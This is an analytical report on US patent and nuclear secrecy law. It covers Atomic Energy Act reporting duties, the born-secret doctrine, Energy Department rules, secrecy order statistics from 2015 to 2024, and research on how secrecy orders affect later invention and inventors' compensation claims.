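On paper, section 151 closes the biggest gap in the patent secrecy system. An inventor who chooses a trade secret over a patent can avoid the Invention Secrecy Act, but still has to report the invention under section 151. The duty depends on the invention's subject and usefulness, so the inventor does not have to judge whether it is dangerous. This makes the rule easier to apply, but also extends it to a great deal of harmless engineering.

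There is little evidence on whether inventors have obeyed the duty to report. In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations described the duty and gave counts of the department's secrecy orders and compensation claims, but it did not say how many reports had been received or identify anyone punished for failing to file one. Section 151 has no penalty of its own, although the 1954 Act had a general penalty section for violations that its other criminal provisions did not cover.

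Indirect evidence suggests that the duty did little in its early years. In 1960, when companies wanted to develop the gas centrifuge for enriching uranium, the Commission's staff said that under the existing access rules it did not "receive reports concerning the private activity", and proposed new conditions to obtain the companies' technical data. A centrifuge is useful in producing special nuclear material, so the reporting duty should already have brought in descriptions of any new inventions. The staff was discussing the access rules, not the reporting duty, and may have wanted more than descriptions, such as test results and design data. Even so, Hewlett's detailed account of the following decade does not show the staff relying on the duty to learn what companies were doing.

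The House committee doubted that inventors had a real choice between filing a patent application and filing a report. An application could lead to a secrecy order, and the Energy Department was sponsoring orders on 76 privately owned applications at the time. An inventor who filed a report instead avoided the order, but the department could then conclude that the invention contained Restricted Data, which would also bar the inventor from discussing it.

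### Compensation

The Act provides compensation to inventors and patent owners in some cases. Owners whose patents it revoked because they covered atomic weapons are entitled to "just compensation". If the agency declares a patent to be of public importance and licenses others to use it, the owner receives a reasonable royalty. Inventors with no right to either can apply for an award. A Patent Compensation Board considers these claims, taking into account the invention's usefulness, novelty, extent of use and federal funding. The Act also requires payment if the government gives a foreign nation Restricted Data based on a private person's patent application. An owner who disputes the amount receives 75 percent of it and can sue for more.

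None of these provisions pays an inventor simply because an idea is Restricted Data. Eric Fygi, the Energy Department's deputy general counsel, confirmed to the House Committee on Government Operations that the Atomic Energy Act had no counterpart to the Invention Secrecy Act's payments for damage caused by secrecy itself. He thought the two laws together let officials avoid unfairness. But an inventor must apply for a patent to claim compensation under the Invention Secrecy Act, so someone who files a section 151 report instead may give up the better claim.

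Few people had tried either route. The board had considered 40 applications by 1980, and only two included claims about secrecy orders. It found no merit in one. The other ended in a $120,000 settlement, and the inventor assigned all rights in the invention to the government.

The Act also gives the agency ownership of any nuclear invention made under a contract or arrangement with it, even one that involved no public money, unless the agency waives its claim. This rule strengthened the "no-fund" contracts that the Commission negotiated with private researchers when it was unsure of its power to control their work by regulation.

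### Did Congress mean to cover private ideas?

The Commission had reason to be unsure. In July 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark told it that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover all atomic work, whoever sponsored it. But he admitted that applying the law to private work was "not lacking in difficulties", and suggested adding words to make clear that the source of the information did not matter. The Commission sent his letter to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which did not act on it.

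For most of the next fifteen years the question rarely arose, because companies worked with Restricted Data under contracts or access permits that bound them to the Commission's rules. Several witnesses still criticized the born-secret principle. Oscar Ruebhausen, a New York lawyer, proposed in 1953 that atomic data should be "born free" unless it fell within narrow categories or the Commission found a reason to keep it secret. In 1956 an expert panel suggested applying the principle only to nuclear weapons. The Commission replied that this would let the military and others make decisions about other atomic secrets.

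In 1964, as more companies worked without the Commission's data, its staff drafted a regulation known as Part 26. Under the draft, Restricted Data explicitly included information from a person who "may never have been engaged in any Government atomic energy activity". Anyone who wanted to share such information would need a permit.

Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, was not convinced that the Act allowed this. He accepted that the definition and the criminal sections, taken alone, could cover private information. But controlling it would have been a drastic step, and he thought Congress would have mentioned it when explaining the Act's other controls. The sections on security clearances dealt with contractors and licensees. The power to make rules protecting Restricted Data covered data that people received through activities authorized by the Act, which is not how an independent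 inventor would have obtained it.

Franklin Parks, the Commission's lawyer, conceded that these arguments had "substantial merit", but answered that Barrett was reading each section in isolation and forgetting how determined Congress had been in 1946 to protect the secret of the bomb. The Justice Department eventually agreed to the regulation on the condition that the Commission remove specific references to criminal penalties, a compromise that addressed enforcement more than Barrett's arguments.

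When the Commission published the proposal in 1967, the New York City Bar Association called its legal basis "fragile". It said the hearings and reports on both Acts did not mention private data, because important private research began only after 1954. It also thought the regulation violated the First Amendment. Harold Green, a law professor who had worked for the Commission, accepted that the statute authorized the regulation but questioned whether the Constitution allowed it. The Commissioners considered another revision in January 1969, sent the legal questions out for further study, and never issued Part 26.

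Later writers divided along similar lines. Quist treated the text as settling that information need not belong to the government to be Restricted Data. Cheh accepted that the definition was broad enough to cover private information, but found considerable evidence elsewhere in the Act that Congress had government information in mind. She argued that courts should not read an unclear statute as authorizing something of doubtful constitutionality. Hewlett showed that the Commission had relied on the born-secret principle throughout its existence, though the agency's belief does not establish what Congress intended.

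The bar association overstated the silence of the legislative record. Patterson had told the Senate committee in 1946 that existing law did not cover the discoveries of private people, and the committee then wrote a definition with no exception for them. This is probably the best evidence that Congress meant to include private ideas, but it rests on only one remark in a long set of hearings, made when the government was about to take over the whole field. Congress seems to have chosen words that cover independent inventors without seriously discussing what should happen to them.

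### The Energy Department's current rules

The Energy Department inherited the Commission's secrets and the unresolved question. It first put its procedures for Restricted Data into a regulation, 10 CFR part 1045, in 1997. The department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) replaced them with the present version.

Under the regulation, the government claims authority over private work, but that authority is difficult to use. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data*, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can determine that information generated privately in the United States, outside a government contract, is Restricted Data. They must make the determination in writing and cannot delegate it. The department must then announce it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. According to the Code of Federal Regulations'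 *Can information generated by private entities*, the notice need not give any details and must protect both national security and the private party's interests. The first such determination, on June 26, 2001, concerned a laser process for separating isotopes.

This decision is made at a much higher level than a patent secrecy order, which staff far below a cabinet secretary have long handled. The requirement is also hard to reconcile with the Act. If private information is secret from birth, the Secretary's signature only recognizes a status it already has. If it becomes secret only when the Secretary signs, the department has in practice given up the born-secret principle for private work. The regulation's wording, that the department "may classify" private information, suggests the second reading, but a regulation cannot change the statutory definition. An author who published before any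 determination could cite the regulation in defense, while prosecutors could cite the Act.

Other provisions are less favorable to outsiders. An unauthorized release does not automatically declassify information, although officials will consider declassifying it if the release is authoritative or credible enough. People with access to Restricted Data may not confirm or comment on what they see in print, so they cannot warn an author that a draft contains a secret. The department can also classify new information in a subject it has already released, unless the information has spread widely in the open literature. That departs from what Fields told Congress in 1956. However, the regulation requires the department to review its classification guides at least every five years, and anyone may propose declassifying information.

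Part 1045 implements the Act's sections on controlling and declassifying information, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Introduction*. Section 151, which requires inventors to report, is not among them, so this regulation provides no procedure for those reports.

The regulation now appears to have an expiry date. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), issued in May with a planned effective date of July 13, makes many of the department's rules lapse unless the department extends them. PolicyRisk's *DOE Rules Will Self-Destruct Unless Renewed Every Five Years* lists part 1045 among those with a five-year limit, which would end in July 2031. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* shows that the official text of part 1045 did change around the planned effective date. If the regulation lapsed, the requirement for the Secretary's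 personal decision would also end, but the Act's definition of Restricted Data would remain.

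## How many inventions are kept secret, and for how long

The Patent Office counts secrecy orders, which makes them much easier to study than Restricted Data. There were 6,471 orders in effect on September 30, 2024, the end of the government's fiscal year. During that fiscal year, the office issued 356 new orders and lifted 40.

The House Committee on Government Operations reported 3,435 secrecy orders in midsummer 1951, while Congress was considering the Invention Secrecy Act, and 6,149 at the end of 1958. For the next 20 years the number ranged between 4,100 and 5,100. It had risen to 5,909 by 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and fallen to 4,915 by fiscal 2005.

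Since then, every published total has been higher than the one before. The Federation of American Scientists reported 4,942 orders for fiscal 2006, 5,081 for 2009, 5,241 for 2011 and 5,445 for 2013. These figures became public largely because the federation kept requesting them under the Freedom of Information Act. In 1980 the Commissioner of Patents had to send Congress an annual report, but it did not mention invention secrecy.

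Steven Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the US Patent and Trademark Office's figures for fiscal 2020 to 2024, and an older edition covers 2015 to 2019. Aftergood directed the Federation of American Scientists' work on government secrecy.

| Fiscal year | In effect at year end | New orders | Orders lifted | New John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5,579 | 95 | 36 | 15 |
| 2016 | 5,680 | 121 | 20 | 49 |
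| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2019 | 5,878 | 88 | 2 | 48 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

New secrecy orders nearly tripled in 2024. The Navy sponsored 168, up from 55 the year before, and the Air Force sponsored 113, up from 43. The Defense Technology Security Administration, a Pentagon office that deals with exports of sensitive technology, sponsored 46, up from 2. The table doesn't include a reason for the increase. Orders on classified applications rose from 8 to 94, so part of the increase may be due to more filings on work that was already secret, rather than to officials becoming stricter.

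### How long an order lasts

These totals add up. The office began fiscal 2017 with 5,680 orders, added 132 and lifted 28, which leaves 5,784, the number it reported. The same calculation works for every year from 2016 to 2024, so the office must be counting any orders that expire without renewal among those lifted.

The number of secrecy orders lifted each year varies too much for a single year's rate to be a reliable way to estimate how long a typical order lasts. In 2017 the office lifted about 0.5 percent of the orders it had at the start of the year, and at that rate it would need about 200 years to lift them all. The same calculation gives 75 years for 2018, when the office lifted 77 orders, and nearly 2,900 years for 2019, when it lifted two. It gives no finite estimate for 2021, when the office lifted none.

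Dividing the total by the number of new orders, instead of the number lifted, gives 44 years for 2017 and 18 years for 2024. This method works only if about as many orders end each year as begin, and in recent years far more have begun than ended.

The yearly totals don't show how old each order was when it ended, so they can't be used to calculate an average duration. The 28 orders lifted in 2017 could all have dated from 2016 or all from the 1960s, and the published figures would be the same, with thousands of other inventors still waiting.

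At least four in five of the secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024 were at least ten years old. The patent office issued 1,195 orders from fiscal 2015 through fiscal 2024. Even if all of those were still in effect, the other 5,276 must date from before October 2014. This does not mean that a new order has a four-in-five chance of lasting ten years, because long-lived orders accumulate in year-end totals, while an order that ends after eight months may never appear in one.

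Secrecy orders used to end much more often. The House Committee on Government Operations found that the Armed Services Patent Advisory Board had requested over 41,000 of them in 40 years. Only about 5,000 were in effect at a time, so if the Patent Office granted nearly all of those requests, roughly 36,000 orders had ended by 1980. Even excluding the more than 11,000 orders from the Second World War, that is an average of several hundred endings a year, compared with 24 a year from 2015 to 2024.

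Secrecy orders ended at a much higher rate between 1951 and 1979, when the law did not require agencies to review them each year, than they do now that it does. This casts some doubt on the idea that yearly renewal is the inventor's main protection. There may be an innocent explanation. The patent office issues far fewer orders than it did then, and those left over from earlier decades may be the ones agencies have the best reasons to keep. But habitual renewal could also explain results like those of 2021, when agencies renewed more than 5,900 orders and lifted none.

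### The order that outlived its secret

A secrecy order can continue after officials have released the thing it protects, as happened with Conductron's radar-absorbing tiles. The Patent Office imposed the order in November 1963, and the Air Force declassified the tiles in 1970. The classified scrap was expensive to dispose of because only a high-temperature blast furnace could destroy it. The molten metal would have kept some of the electrical properties that made the tiles secret and stuck to the furnace walls, so the furnace would have become classified too.

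When the Air Force declassified the tiles, it cited these problems, the state of the art and the time since the original decision. The secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force for another four years and five months. Dale Grimes and three other inventors received their patent in February 1976, more than twelve years after the order began. By then the patent belonged to McDonnell Douglas, which had bought Conductron.

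The delay may have mattered commercially. In June 1970 Conductron told the Air Force that the material would be ideal for antenna design and for anechoic chambers, rooms built to absorb reflected waves. The advisory board's manual required officials to treat any application under a secrecy order as classified until the order ended, whatever had happened to the product.

In July 1980 the board was considering a draft letter that described the system differently. According to the letter, an order stays in effect while any part of the application is classified, and the agency asks for the order to be removed once no part is. By that account, the Conductron order should have ended in 1970, unless something else in the application was still secret. A simpler explanation for the delay is that the disposal bill gave the Air Force a reason to look at the tiles again, and nobody had a similar reason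 to look at the application. The House committee chose this example to criticize the system, so the case doesn't show how often such delays occur.

Recent records don't help much either. The Federation of American Scientists asked the Patent Office whether any of the inventions released from secrecy in 2018 had since received patents, and the office answered that it had no record of any.

### How many orders fall on private inventors

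Most secrecy orders cover work that the government sponsored. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that secrecy in those cases "amounts to the government silencing itself." John Doe orders, which cover private inventions, made up 39 of the 132 new orders in 2017 (30 percent) and 270 of the 1,195 over the ten years in the table (23 percent).

The share was 37 percent in the first five of those years and 11 percent in the last five. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, a law review article on private inventors, gives an average of 15 John Doe orders a year for the later period. The Federation of American Scientists (2007) counted 53 in fiscal 2007. Nestor's average is correct, but the yearly counts varied widely, with 29 orders in 2021, 1 in 2022, 25 in 2023 and 0 in 2024. The number of sensitive inventions by private inventors probably did not vary that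 much. A change in how officials sorted the orders seems at least as likely an explanation.

The figures also give reason to doubt that private inventors usually get Type III orders, the broadest ban. In 2020 there were 21 John Doe orders but only four Type III orders. Even if those four, the single Type II order and all six orders from outside the Defense Department went to private inventors, the other ten John Doe orders must have been Type I, which allows wide use of the invention within the United States. In 2024 there were 102 Type III orders and no John Doe orders, so every Type III order covered work in which the government had an interest.

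Nobody seems to publish how many of the 6,471 orders in effect are John Doe orders, since the table counts them only when they are new. *Inventors Digest* appears to have mixed the two kinds of count when it reported 43,877 patents under secrecy orders in a decade, with just 351 of them from John Does. Fewer than 5,100 orders were in effect at the end of any year from 2005 to 2009, so the larger number looks like about nine yearly totals added together, which counts a long-lasting order again every year. The smaller number looks like a count of new orders. Dividing 351 by 43,877 therefore makes it seem that private inventors receive less than 1 percent of orders, when their share of new ones has often been a quarter or more.

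Even the total number of secrecy orders is tiny compared with the number of patent applications. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) describes a court motion in which two unions, including the patent examiners' union, argued that the Patent Office does little national security work. According to the motion, 25 of nearly 9,000 examiners screen applications as a side duty, spending little more than two minutes on each. With 600,000 applications a year, that comes to roughly 800 hours per screener.

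The motion also said that about 50 applications a year end up under secrecy. That was about right for 2020, but it is well under half the ten-year average and a seventh of the 2024 figure. The unions had an interest in making the work look minor. They may also have counted total applications differently from the Patent Office, whose director told Congress that it received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025, 2 percent more than the year before (Squires 2026). By the office's count, about one application in 1,300 led to a secrecy order in 2024.

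If the number of applications in 2017 was between those two totals, one in 3,600 to 4,500 led to a secrecy order that year, and one in 12,000 to 15,000 led to a John Doe order.

Aftergood's tables do not include referrals, so it is harder to compare secrecy orders with the number of applications that defense agencies reviewed. In fiscal 1979 the screeners referred 4.5 percent of applications, and 5 percent of those received an order. If they still referred the same share in 2017, agencies would have reviewed more than 20,000 applications and requested secrecy for well under 1 percent of them. That is only a guess, and an agency does not need a referral to seek an order on its own invention. Still, it suggests that for each private inventor the government puts under an order, its officials read applications from hundreds of others without restricting them.

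### The missing nuclear numbers

The Energy Department sponsored 34 of the 1,195 new secrecy orders from 2015 to 2024, and never more than seven in a year. This is the closest thing to a current count of secret nuclear inventions, but it is a poor estimate because it can include work that the department paid for and leaves out everything that never reached the Patent Office.

It may be impossible to count all the private nuclear information that is secret. If an idea is Restricted Data from the moment someone has it, there is no secrecy order to count and perhaps no document. That person may not know the idea is secret, and the Department of Energy may be unaware of them both.

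Inventors send reports under section 151 of the Atomic Energy Act to a single department, which could easily publish a yearly total without revealing their contents, much as the Patent Office does with secrecy orders. The department's decisions to classify private information do at least leave a public record in the Federal Register.

The public record does not show whether inventors send the department thousands of reports a year or almost none, so nobody outside the government can judge whether the duty to report works. The record on patents had similar gaps in 1980. Neither the advisory board nor the Patent Office kept track of compensation paid to inventors, and agencies could record their interests in patents in a secret register.

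### What a count cannot measure

Even an accurate count of secrecy orders could overstate the number of secret inventions. An inventor may file several applications that build on one another, so 6,471 orders may cover fewer than 6,471 inventions. Some of those inventions may also already be public. Nestor points out that US law lets inventors publish first and still apply for a patent within a year, and that Congress widened this exception, particularly for disclosures abroad, in a reform that took effect in 2013. An order issued after such a publication is still counted, though it protects very little.

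The totals also count trivial and vital orders equally. In 1950 the Navy's lawyer thought that a patent application for the wartime hull paint HP-15 would deserve secrecy. Years later the Navy developed another paint, advertised as keeping hulls free of barnacles for up to five years. It obtained three patents on paints of this type, none of which was placed under a secrecy order, and licensed them to 24 companies. Both judgments may have been right for their time. To know whether secrecy prevented harm, one would have to know whether an enemy would have read the application, could have made the paint from it, and would not have found the recipe some other way.

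Counts of secrecy orders also can't include inventions that people chose not to submit to the Patent Office. The number of John Doe orders would fall to zero either if fear of secrecy kept every private weapons inventor from applying or if private inventors had stopped inventing weapons.

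## Measured effects of secrecy orders on invention

Researchers can rarely measure whether secrecy orders change what people invent, because they cannot see applications that are still secret. But late in 1945 the Patent Office released thousands of secret applications at once. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) traces what became of those inventions and their owners.

### The wartime program

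During the war, patent examiners sent defense-related applications to a new War Division, where staff from four agencies could review them. The patent office issued a secrecy order as soon as one agency recommended it. The other agencies had to agree before an order could be lifted early, which could take two to six months. One reviewer said he asked whether an invention bore directly on the war effort and whether the information could help the enemy.

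By June 14, 1945, the office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. The share was far higher in some fields. Among applications that later became patents, more than 60 percent in radar and more than 70 percent in cryptography were secret in each field's peak year. Fewer than 800 orders, most of them on nuclear energy, remained in force after the mass release that November. Two cryptographic applications stayed secret until 2000.

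Gross searched the archives of three wartime agencies and identified 8,475 of the secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He also found 13,131 patents that officials had reviewed for secrecy and cleared. Officials had picked out important inventions, and later patents cited the secret ones over one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same field and year. (A citation is a reference to an earlier, related patent, and in this period examiners added most of them.) Without the cleared patents for comparison, the effects of importance could be mistaken for the effects of secrecy.

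### Which firms stopped patenting

Gross studied firms that had patented in a broad field before 1940 and had received at least one secrecy order in it. He calculated each firm's secrecy rate, the share of its applications in that field from 1940 to 1945 that received orders. He then tested whether firms with higher rates became less likely than before the war to obtain any patents in the field from applications filed over a five-year period.

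The estimates below compare a firm whose wartime applications in a field were all secret with a firm that had almost no secret ones. They show the percentage-point change since 1930–34 in the chance of patenting in that field.

| Firms | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27.0 | −30.4 | −24.5 |
| Without a government research contract | −39.6 | −38.2 | −25.5 |
| With a government research contract | +11.9 | +8.8 | +2.6 |
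| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67.0 | −64.6 | −40.1 |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | −21.7 | −18.1 | −17.9 |

The estimates for contractors and for larger firms are too imprecise to rule out zero effect. The contractors worked for the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which funded much of the wartime military research. They therefore had a customer who could use a secret invention, whereas other firms often had no one to sell to.

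Some firms seem to have stopped patenting for a time. Firms with high secrecy rates across all their work were about 36 percentage points less likely to patent anything in 1951–55 and about 21 points less likely in 1956–60, though the later estimate is weaker. Gross describes firms as shifting their patenting away from the affected fields, but his estimates show only that they left those fields, not which fields they moved to.

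I would not put much weight on the largest numbers.

The estimated fall reaches 85 points for firms whose pre-war patents were all in one technology, but that figure is based on 87 firms. Those that later had high secrecy rates were already patenting less than the others in 1935–39, before any firm could have received an order.

The sample selection may also exaggerate the effect. A firm that filed only one wartime application in a field is in the sample only if that application was secret, so its secrecy rate is 100 percent, while a firm with fifty applications might have a rate of 5 percent. Firms that file rarely are also more likely to go five years without a patent for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Gross compares each firm with its own earlier record, which removes constant differences between firms. But the sample includes only firms that patented before the war, whether or not they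 patented afterwards, so some of the fall in patenting among small firms would probably have happened without secrecy.

The fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly before World War II and kept growing after it, apart from a drop in 1946–48 that may reflect the end of wartime research. Gross had no clean comparison group and draws no firm conclusion about how the orders affected whole fields.

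### Products missing from a catalog

Gross used Du Pont's catalogs to test whether secrecy kept products off the market. Du Pont was the largest American chemical manufacturer and the firm with the most secrecy orders. He listed 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war, 45 of them in the titles of secret patents. None of those 45 appears in the 1944 catalog, and only one appears in the 1946 catalog. Of the other 527 terms, 50 appear in 1944 and 59 in 1946. By the 1955–56 edition the gap had almost closed, with 13 percent of the secret terms listed and 15 percent of the others.

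Secrecy orders would produce this pattern if they delayed sales, but the numbers are small. If the secret terms had appeared as often as the others, the 1944 catalog would have contained about four of them. The pattern also comes mainly from terms in other companies' patents, so Du Pont may not have been holding back its own inventions but may have been unable to license or resell those of other companies. Customers may have found substitutes in the meantime.

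### Later inventions

Because most orders ended together, an application filed in 1940 stayed secret much longer than one filed in 1945. Secrecy delayed patents on 1940 applications by about two and a half years but did not measurably delay those on 1945 applications. Gross used this difference to test whether longer secrecy led to fewer later inventions.

Long secrecy apparently reduced later citations to patents from firms without government research contracts. Among these firms' patents, secret ones filed in 1940 were about 6.5 percentage points less likely than comparable patents to receive even one citation by 1979. Those filed in 1945 were about 6 points more likely to receive one, as one would expect of important inventions that secrecy had barely delayed. Contractors' patents showed no such pattern, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with military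 suppliers. All patents combined showed no clear effect.

Gross found little sign that officials became choosier during the war, which could have made the later secret patents better. The share of reviewed applications that received orders rose from about 25 percent in 1941 to 40 percent in 1945, which suggests, if anything, looser standards. Firms' citations of their own earlier patents also did not depend on how long the secrecy lasted. A secrecy order does not hide an invention from its owner, so it should not affect these citations, whereas better inventions should have attracted more citations from everyone, including their owners.

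Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one. The difference faded at longer intervals. Gross therefore thinks that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but that inventors did not permanently forget the ideas.

Patents only began to list citations in February 1947, so this method misses anything patented earlier. As a check, Gross tracked 561 new words from the titles of non-contractors' patents. Words from secret patents filed in 1940 appeared in fewer later titles than other new words from that year. Words from secret patents filed in 1943 and 1944 did not show the same shortfall.

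### Whether the secrets stayed out of print

Gross also used new words to test whether secrecy worked. If secret inventions had leaked into print, the terms describing them should have spread during the war. He took 1,143 words that first appeared in patent titles between 1940 and 1945, nearly 100 of them in the titles of secret patents. He then counted how often they appeared each year in the full text of non-secret patents and in books scanned by Google.

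Before 1945, words from secret patents became no more common than other new words. In 1945 their use jumped in both patents and books, and it stayed higher for at least ten years. Words from applications that officials had reviewed and cleared showed no similar jump in books, which makes it less likely that the end of the war had simply raised interest in all military technology.

The secrets appear to have stayed out of public view, although secrecy orders may not be the only reason. The government also classified its own military research, and contractors owned most of the secret patents. A count of words in American patents and scanned books also cannot show what foreign governments learned from spies, captured equipment or their own laboratories.

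### Peacetime orders under the 1951 Act

*Do patents enable disclosure?* (De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) studied orders under the Invention Secrecy Act. It started with 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under secrecy orders, and excluded those with foreign owners.

Nobody can cite a patent that is still secret, so de Rassenfosse and colleagues looked at citations to the older patents it built on. Suppose a secret antenna design from 1988 improved on a patent from 1983. If the 1988 design had become public, other engineers might have developed it further, and some of their patents would also have cited the 1983 patent. A shortage of citations to the 1983 patent can therefore reveal inventions that secrecy prevented.

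The study matched each older patent that a secret invention built on with others from the same technical class and year that had received exactly the same number of citations up to the date of the secrecy order. The only intended difference was whether the next invention to build on the older patent became secret or public. The main comparison covers 505 older patents behind secret inventions and 1,244 behind public ones, and includes only orders that lasted more than three years.

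While the orders were in force, patents on the secret inventions received about 1.35 fewer citations each. The fall is substantial by every measure, but its exact size is uncertain. De Rassenfosse and colleagues put it at about 40 percent, dividing by the average for the secret and comparison patents together. Dividing by the average for the comparison patents alone gives about 36 percent. A statistical model designed for counts gives 29 percent, and a measure based on similar wording instead of citations gives about a quarter.

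They also checked orders that had lasted less than a year. The Patent Office did not publish applications then, and a typical patent took about 23 months to issue, so such a short order should not have changed what the public could read. They found no significant effect.

The gap did not close when secrecy ended. In the five years after the secret patents became public, the older patents behind them gained an average of 1.3 citations each, against 2.5 in the comparison group. Gross found that the wartime effect faded over time. The results are not strictly comparable, because Gross counted citations to the secret patents themselves and compared long with short secrecy, whereas de Rassenfosse and colleagues compared secrecy with publication. Still, both studies suggest that later inventors did not fully make up for the lost time.

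Neither study shows that the missing inventions were a net loss to the country. Engineers who did not learn about a secret antenna presumably worked on something else. Secrecy orders are also partly meant to reduce follow-on work, since an enemy's engineers might otherwise build on the invention. De Rassenfosse and colleagues treat the fall in follow-on work both as a loss to society and as evidence that the Act works.

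### How far the wartime results apply today

Secrecy orders are much rarer now than during World War II, when about one in 25 patent applications received one. Gross counts 1,171 orders for 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000. A wartime radar firm could expect repeated orders and had good reason to change direction, while most firms today will never receive one. Even if each order harms later work as much as it did in the 1940s, the total harm should be far smaller.

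The loss of follow-on inventions was probably not limited to the war, since de Rassenfosse and colleagues also found it in peacetime. They found no significant difference between orders imposed during the Cold War and those imposed afterwards. But they did not test whether firms that received orders stopped patenting, so the only evidence of that comes from the 1940s.

Patriotism could have affected the results, though neither study measured it. Inventors may have accepted secrecy more readily during the war, and might try harder to avoid the Patent Office under a similar order in peacetime. On the other hand, wartime firms had plenty of other work, and total patenting fell by almost half by 1943 as the country shifted resources to military production.

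The results are harder to extend to very long orders. The peacetime sample contains only orders that the government eventually lifted, which lasted 4.1 years on average and 23 at most. Most of the orders in effect in 2024 were already at least ten years old. Within the sample, orders of at least six years reduced citations by 43 percent, barely more than the 41 percent for all orders over three years. These figures do not show the effect after thirty years, when an invention may be obsolete or someone else may have found it independently.

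The peacetime study also has no separate results for John Doe orders. The closest evidence on private inventors is still the wartime finding that firms without research contracts seem to have suffered most of the harm.

### Patents not filed and research not done

Firms that stopped patenting in a field may have given up the research or kept their results as trade secrets. Both can be chilling effects, but only giving up the research is a loss of invention.

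Gross thinks the wartime firms probably cut back on research, because small firms reacted most strongly and earlier work on trade-secret laws suggested that large firms are more likely to switch between patents and secrecy. This argument is indirect, and it is weaker if the small firms' results partly reflect the choice of sample. He suggests that firms may have stayed away from their old lines of research because returning was expensive, or because Congress made patent secrecy permanent in the early 1950s, though only the second reason involves fear of another order.

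De Rassenfosse and colleagues faced the same problem, since companies that knew a field was sensitive might have kept inventing without applying for patents. Defense contractors should have known best which fields were sensitive, yet their citations fell by 27 percent, compared with 72 percent for other organizations. Citations also fell in technical classes where no patent in the period had received a secrecy order. The fall was concentrated among inventors more than 500 kilometers away, with no clear effect within 100 kilometers, where people might hear about new work without reading a patent.

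Engineers' ignorance of secret inventions explains these patterns better than fear of secrecy orders does. Engineers who never learn about an invention cannot build on it, even if nothing has deterred them from doing research. The peacetime study is therefore good evidence that secrecy slows the spread of ideas, but it provides little evidence about whether the threat of an order stops people from starting research.

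That threat is difficult to measure directly. Gross explains that comparing a firm's applications before and after its first secrecy order fails because a firm can receive an order only if it has filed an application, and firms tend to file in bursts. Its other applications will therefore cluster around that date even if the order changes nothing. Comparing firms with high and low secrecy rates avoids this problem but misses everyone who never applied for a patent. Separating hidden research from abandoned research would require records of what firms spent, whom they employed and which projects they closed.

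Another method is to ask people. In 2012 the Patent Office requested comments on whether to extend secrecy orders to economically important inventions. According to Gross, patent owners' and lawyers' associations answered that this would discourage research or drive it out of the patent system. In August 1945, officials from the wartime agencies had similarly feared that peacetime secrecy would push invention underground. These were predictions, and the associations had an interest in the outcome. A proper survey would have to ask researchers who had already left a field what they gave up and why, and could not rely only on replies from those who were angry.

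Neither study measures chilling effects in nuclear or cryptographic research. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents, most of which stayed secret for years after the mass release, and reported no separate results for cryptography. In de Rassenfosse and colleagues' matched sample, the patent classes for nuclear reactions and cryptography each account for at most seven of the 725 secret patents. Researchers in both fields have described work that they or others gave up, but such accounts cannot show how common the experience was.

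The effects of secrecy are also hard to measure in nuclear research, because information can be Restricted Data without anyone issuing an order. One could count private papers and patents in a subject before and after the Atomic Energy Commission declassified it, as it did with much of basic science in 1948. But a rise might come from the newly released government research rather than from private researchers who had been waiting until it was safe to publish.

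## What courts have decided about secrecy and compensation

Few inventors have sought compensation, and those who claimed for the secrecy itself have mostly lost their cases. An inventor has to prove an individual loss, often on a product that the law kept off the market, whereas researchers can estimate what secrecy cost a group of firms without knowing what it cost any one of them.

### Claims and settlements

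Under 35 U.S.C. 183, the compensation section of the Invention Secrecy Act, inventors can seek compensation for damage caused by a secrecy order and for government use of the invention that results from their disclosure. An inventor whose patent is being withheld can apply to the agency that requested the order as soon as the Patent Office finds the invention otherwise patentable. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair. The inventor can then sue for the rest in a federal district court or in the Court of Claims (now the Court of Federal Claims), which hears money claims against the government. Inventors who never applied to the agency can sue in the Court of Claims, but only after they receive the patent.

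Witnesses told the House Committee on Government Operations in 1980 that the Defense Department had received 29 administrative claims since 1945. It had denied ten, settled three before the inventor sued and settled five during a lawsuit. Five more were in litigation, one was the subject of a private relief bill (a bill in Congress to help a named person), and five were pending. The committee put this at about one claim for every thousand secrecy orders that the advisory board had requested. With more than 41,000 orders, the rate was closer to one in 1,400.

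A low rate of claims does not prove that the system was failing inventors, because a contractor that sells a secret device to the Air Force may have nothing to claim for. But the committee also found that few claims were resolved quickly or satisfactorily without a lawsuit, and it called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". Agencies had little reason to settle and could demand nearly as much evidence as they would have obtained in court.

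Two of the largest settlements went to big companies with radar inventions. In 1961 International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT) accepted $1 million for past claims, plus license fees of up to $300,000 a year for five years and $200,000 a year for the next seven. In 1977 General Electric settled a lawsuit for $400,000, and the government paid another $875,000 for a license to keep using the invention. Secrecy orders had covered both patent applications from 1941 to 1945, but the companies sought compensation for the government's use of their inventions, including in foreign aid programs, rather than for the secrecy orders. The Army's lawyers said damage from secrecy was often a small part of such settlements.

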